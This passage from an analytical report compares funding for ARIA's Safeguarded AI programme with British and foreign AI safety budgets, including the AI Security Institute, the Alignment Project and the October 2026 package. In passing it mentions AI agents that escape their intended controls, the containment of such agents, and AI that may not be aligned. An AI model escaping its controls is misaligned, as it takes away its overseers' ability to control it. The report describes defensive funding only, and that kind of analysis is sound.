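ARIA may also have added money from its general budget, since £10.7 million is only about 5% of the £220 million it has for 2026–27. But it described the programme as "backed by £59m" before the cancellations and has continued to do so since announcing the eight projects, which is weak evidence that the total has stayed the same.

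ARIA may instead have committed only part of the £18 million. "Fully funded" may mean that it has set the money aside for TA1, not that it has signed agreements for all of it. Unpublished increases to the TA1 awards signed by September 2025, each up to half of the award's original value, could total up to £11.6 million. The published increase of about £0.6 million for Topos Research UK brings the maximum to £12.2 million. To commit the full £18 million, ARIA would have to put at least £5.8 million into new awards or into increases large enough to publish.

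If the £59 million still has to cover everything and no project ends early, much less than the promised £18 million can have gone to TA1. The awards signed by September 2025 and the eight cybersecurity projects total £51.7 million, which leaves £7.3 million, about two-fifths of the £18 million. A separate attacking team and two awards from the rolling call would cost another £7 million to £10 million, which would use up nearly all of the remaining money or exceed it.

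## How the sum compares with other public funding of AI safety research

Safeguarded AI's £59 million, spread from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, is about £17 million a year. By total size it appears to be the UK's largest grant programme for AI safety, though the government's AI Security Institute has more than three times as much to spend each year. Its ranking also depends on whether proving ordinary software secure counts as AI safety.

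### What makes the sums hard to compare

The £17 million is an average of planned spending. The awards ARIA had signed by September 2025 and the eight cybersecurity projects together total £51.7 million, or £14.8 million a year over the same three and a half years. Government budgets are also uncertain. DSIT describes its research plans to 2030 as a guide that may not match what it spends.

Some totals are given without a time period. ARIA is putting "nearly £50m" into Scaling Trust, a programme on how AI agents can deal securely with one another, but ARIA's page on the funded projects gives no end date. The funding would be about £14 million a year over three and a half years, or £10 million a year over five.

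Safeguarded AI pays outside teams, while the AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff of its own. Those staff have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). University researchers can compete for grants from only part of the institute's budget.

Computing time also complicates the comparison. When the institute's Alignment Project opened in 2025, it had over £15 million for grants. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, listed a further £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Such credits cost the supplier less than their list price and cannot be used to pay salaries. Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity teams pay for computing out of their awards, so the £22 million already includes that cost.

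### Other British programmes

DSIT planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it said would maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, without saying how many years it would cover. If the £120 million were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year, about six times Safeguarded AI's yearly rate.

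The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, is the closest British equivalent to Safeguarded AI as a source of grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant is about £450,000, compared with £582,000 for the awards Safeguarded AI had signed by September 2025 and £2.75 million for its cybersecurity projects.

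Only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million is public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, so the public share is at most about £21 million. It is probably lower, because Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also support the fund. ARIA is another funder, so adding the fund's total to ARIA's own spending would count some money twice.

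It is also unclear whether the project will continue. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Three smaller schemes together come to about £17 million, roughly one year of Safeguarded AI:

- The institute awarded 20 grants, worth about £4 million in total, for research on what happens when hospitals, energy networks and other essential services come to depend on AI, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*.
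- Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million, at up to £200,000 per project, for work on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to the UK government.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between universities, intelligence agencies and industry, started with £8.22 million of government money, as Brian Sims reported in *Security Matters*.

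Scaling Trust is the closest in size to Safeguarded AI. Its teams are building open-source tools for AI agents, including secure environments to run them in and ways to watermark a robot's movements. Two theory teams are drawing on cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. One of their topics is "self-proving" models, which learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer. This is close to Safeguarded AI's original aim. ARIA is still adding teams every quarter.

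### The government's October 2026 package

The autumn Budget included several hundred million pounds for protection against AI risks, but only part of that money is for research, and even less is for AI safety research.

The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is twice the whole budget of Safeguarded AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will support testing, research and the development of technical standards, but does not say how much will go to each.

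The largest item is £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for it. The other £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures. Much of this work is research, and it could limit the damage if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, but it is not about making AI itself safe.

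Most of the cybersecurity money is for running defences. A new centre will receive £70 million to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure with AI tools. A National Cyber Shield will receive £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators that may pay for some research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reports £24 million to protect hospitals, schools and other public services, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will respond to incidents and detect AI agents that escape their intended controls. The unit deals with a central problem in AI safety, but mainly by responding to emergencies.

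More money may follow for what the government calls AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their AI systems. This is different from formal verification, although the two could overlap. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises details in the coming months.

### Programmes abroad

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a much smaller grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It offered $20 million in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, for university research on systems that use machine learning. That is about £15 million at the October 2026 exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

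Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, or roughly £5 million a year. Safeguarded AI's yearly budget is about three times that. The institute has promised up to $1 million of this money to Britain's Alignment Project for research in Canada.

Singapore's AI safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. The centre also worked on privacy and other forms of digital trust, so comparing the full sum with Safeguarded AI's budget would be misleading.

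DARPA is the funder most likely to rival ARIA in formal verification. Its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, funded research on guaranteeing the safety of vehicles and other machines that keep learning while in use. A later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, combined machine learning with logical reasoning to make systems easier to verify. The US defence budget reports DARPA's spending year by year, so neither programme has a single headline figure like ARIA's £59 million.

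### Where Safeguarded AI ranks

| Programme or body | Total | Period | Yearly rate | Kind of figure | Mainly pays for |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | £16.9m | Planned | Outside teams |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m | No end date given | — | Planned | Outside teams |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | One round | — | Awarded, partly private | Outside teams |
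| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.2m | Initial funding | — | Announced | Research partnership |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | One call | — | Offered | Outside teams |
| Systemic safety grants | About £4m | One round | — | Awarded | Outside teams |
| AI Security Institute, core budget | £240m | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60m | Planned | Own staff, testing and research |
| AI Security Institute, extra money | £120m | No period given | — | Announced | Testing, research and standards |
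| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m (£15m) | Rounds in 2023 and 2024 | $10m (£7m) | Offered, partly private | University research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m (about £27m) | Five years from 2024 | C$10m (about £5m) | Planned | Institute and outside research |

The rows should not be added together, because the AI Security Institute may pay for some of its grants from its core budget.

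Safeguarded AI has the largest total of the grant programmes in the table, but it is only slightly ahead of Scaling Trust, which could be larger per year if it runs for less than about three years. The Alignment Project made its awards in a single round, so it may have committed more new money that year than Safeguarded AI did.

Among public bodies, the AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than the others. If Scaling Trust lasted three and a half years, like Safeguarded AI, the two ARIA programmes would together provide about £31 million a year, roughly half of the institute's core annual budget.

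Private funding is on a similar scale. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large American charitable funder of AI safety, invited proposals for technical research and planned to award about $40 million (£30 million) within five months. That is more than 18 months of Safeguarded AI's budget, on average.

Safeguarded AI is the UK's largest public programme in formal verification for AI. It may also be the largest in the world, depending on how much DARPA spends and what "for AI" means. The phrase can cover proving something about an AI system, such as a neural network that controls a power station, or using AI to prove something about ordinary software. Safeguarded AI initially emphasised AI systems but has since moved a large part of its money to verifying ordinary software.

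### Whether secure software counts as AI safety

ARIA argues that society needs to become more resilient as AI becomes more powerful. In the May 2026 thesis, it says that AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, while AI is also getting better at cyberattacks. Secure software protects against criminals who use AI and against AI that acts on its own. Secure software would still help if some developers failed to make their models safe, which matters because no one funder can control what every developer does.

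The tools may also be useful for AI systems themselves. ARIA wants them to cover neural networks that control physical equipment, for which writing a proof by hand may be impractical. One alternative is to use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum slowing to a stop. If a computer can confirm that the quantity always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there, however complicated its controlling network is.

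The government also defines the field broadly. When it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. HM Treasury lists its cyber and biosecurity spending under "AI Security". ARIA's usage is therefore common in government, but the work may not address the same research questions as earlier AI safety funding.

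The case against is that most of this software would need protection even without advanced AI. The thesis suggests verifying operating systems, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), cryptographic libraries and blockchain systems. Researchers were working on several of these long before modern AI, and DARPA's HACMS programme was about cybersecurity, not AI. Proving that a server has no exploitable fault also does not rule out misuse by an AI with legitimate access to it.

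ARIA's plan depends on other people solving part of that problem. The thesis says the benefit of using AI for verification still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and raises the question of whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject a false proof, but people still have to decide what the software should do, and they may rely on AI to help write that down.

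If protection against AI-enabled attacks counts as AI safety research, Safeguarded AI's full £59 million is included and it remains the largest of the grant programmes. But the same definition also covers much of the October package, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for the centre that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure and £60 million for the National Cyber Shield. Each of these sums is larger than Safeguarded AI's, which becomes a much smaller share of public spending.

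Counting only research on the safety of AI systems excludes most of the £22 million for cybersecurity. If the £22 million comes from the £59 million, removing all of it would leave £37 million, or £10.6 million a year. This is slightly too low, because at least one of the eight projects is about containing AI agents. On this count, Safeguarded AI would fall behind Scaling Trust but stay ahead of the Alignment Project. This narrower definition is more useful for comparing research programmes, because it separates work on AI from work that AI has made more urgent.

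An even narrower definition would count only research on making AI models try to do what people intend. The Alignment Project would then rank first. Safeguarded AI would hardly count, even under its original plan, because the gatekeeper was meant to check an untrusted AI from the outside. Few funders define the field so narrowly. Even the Alignment Project offers its researchers help from the AI Security Institute's control team, which studies how to use AI safely when it may not be aligned.
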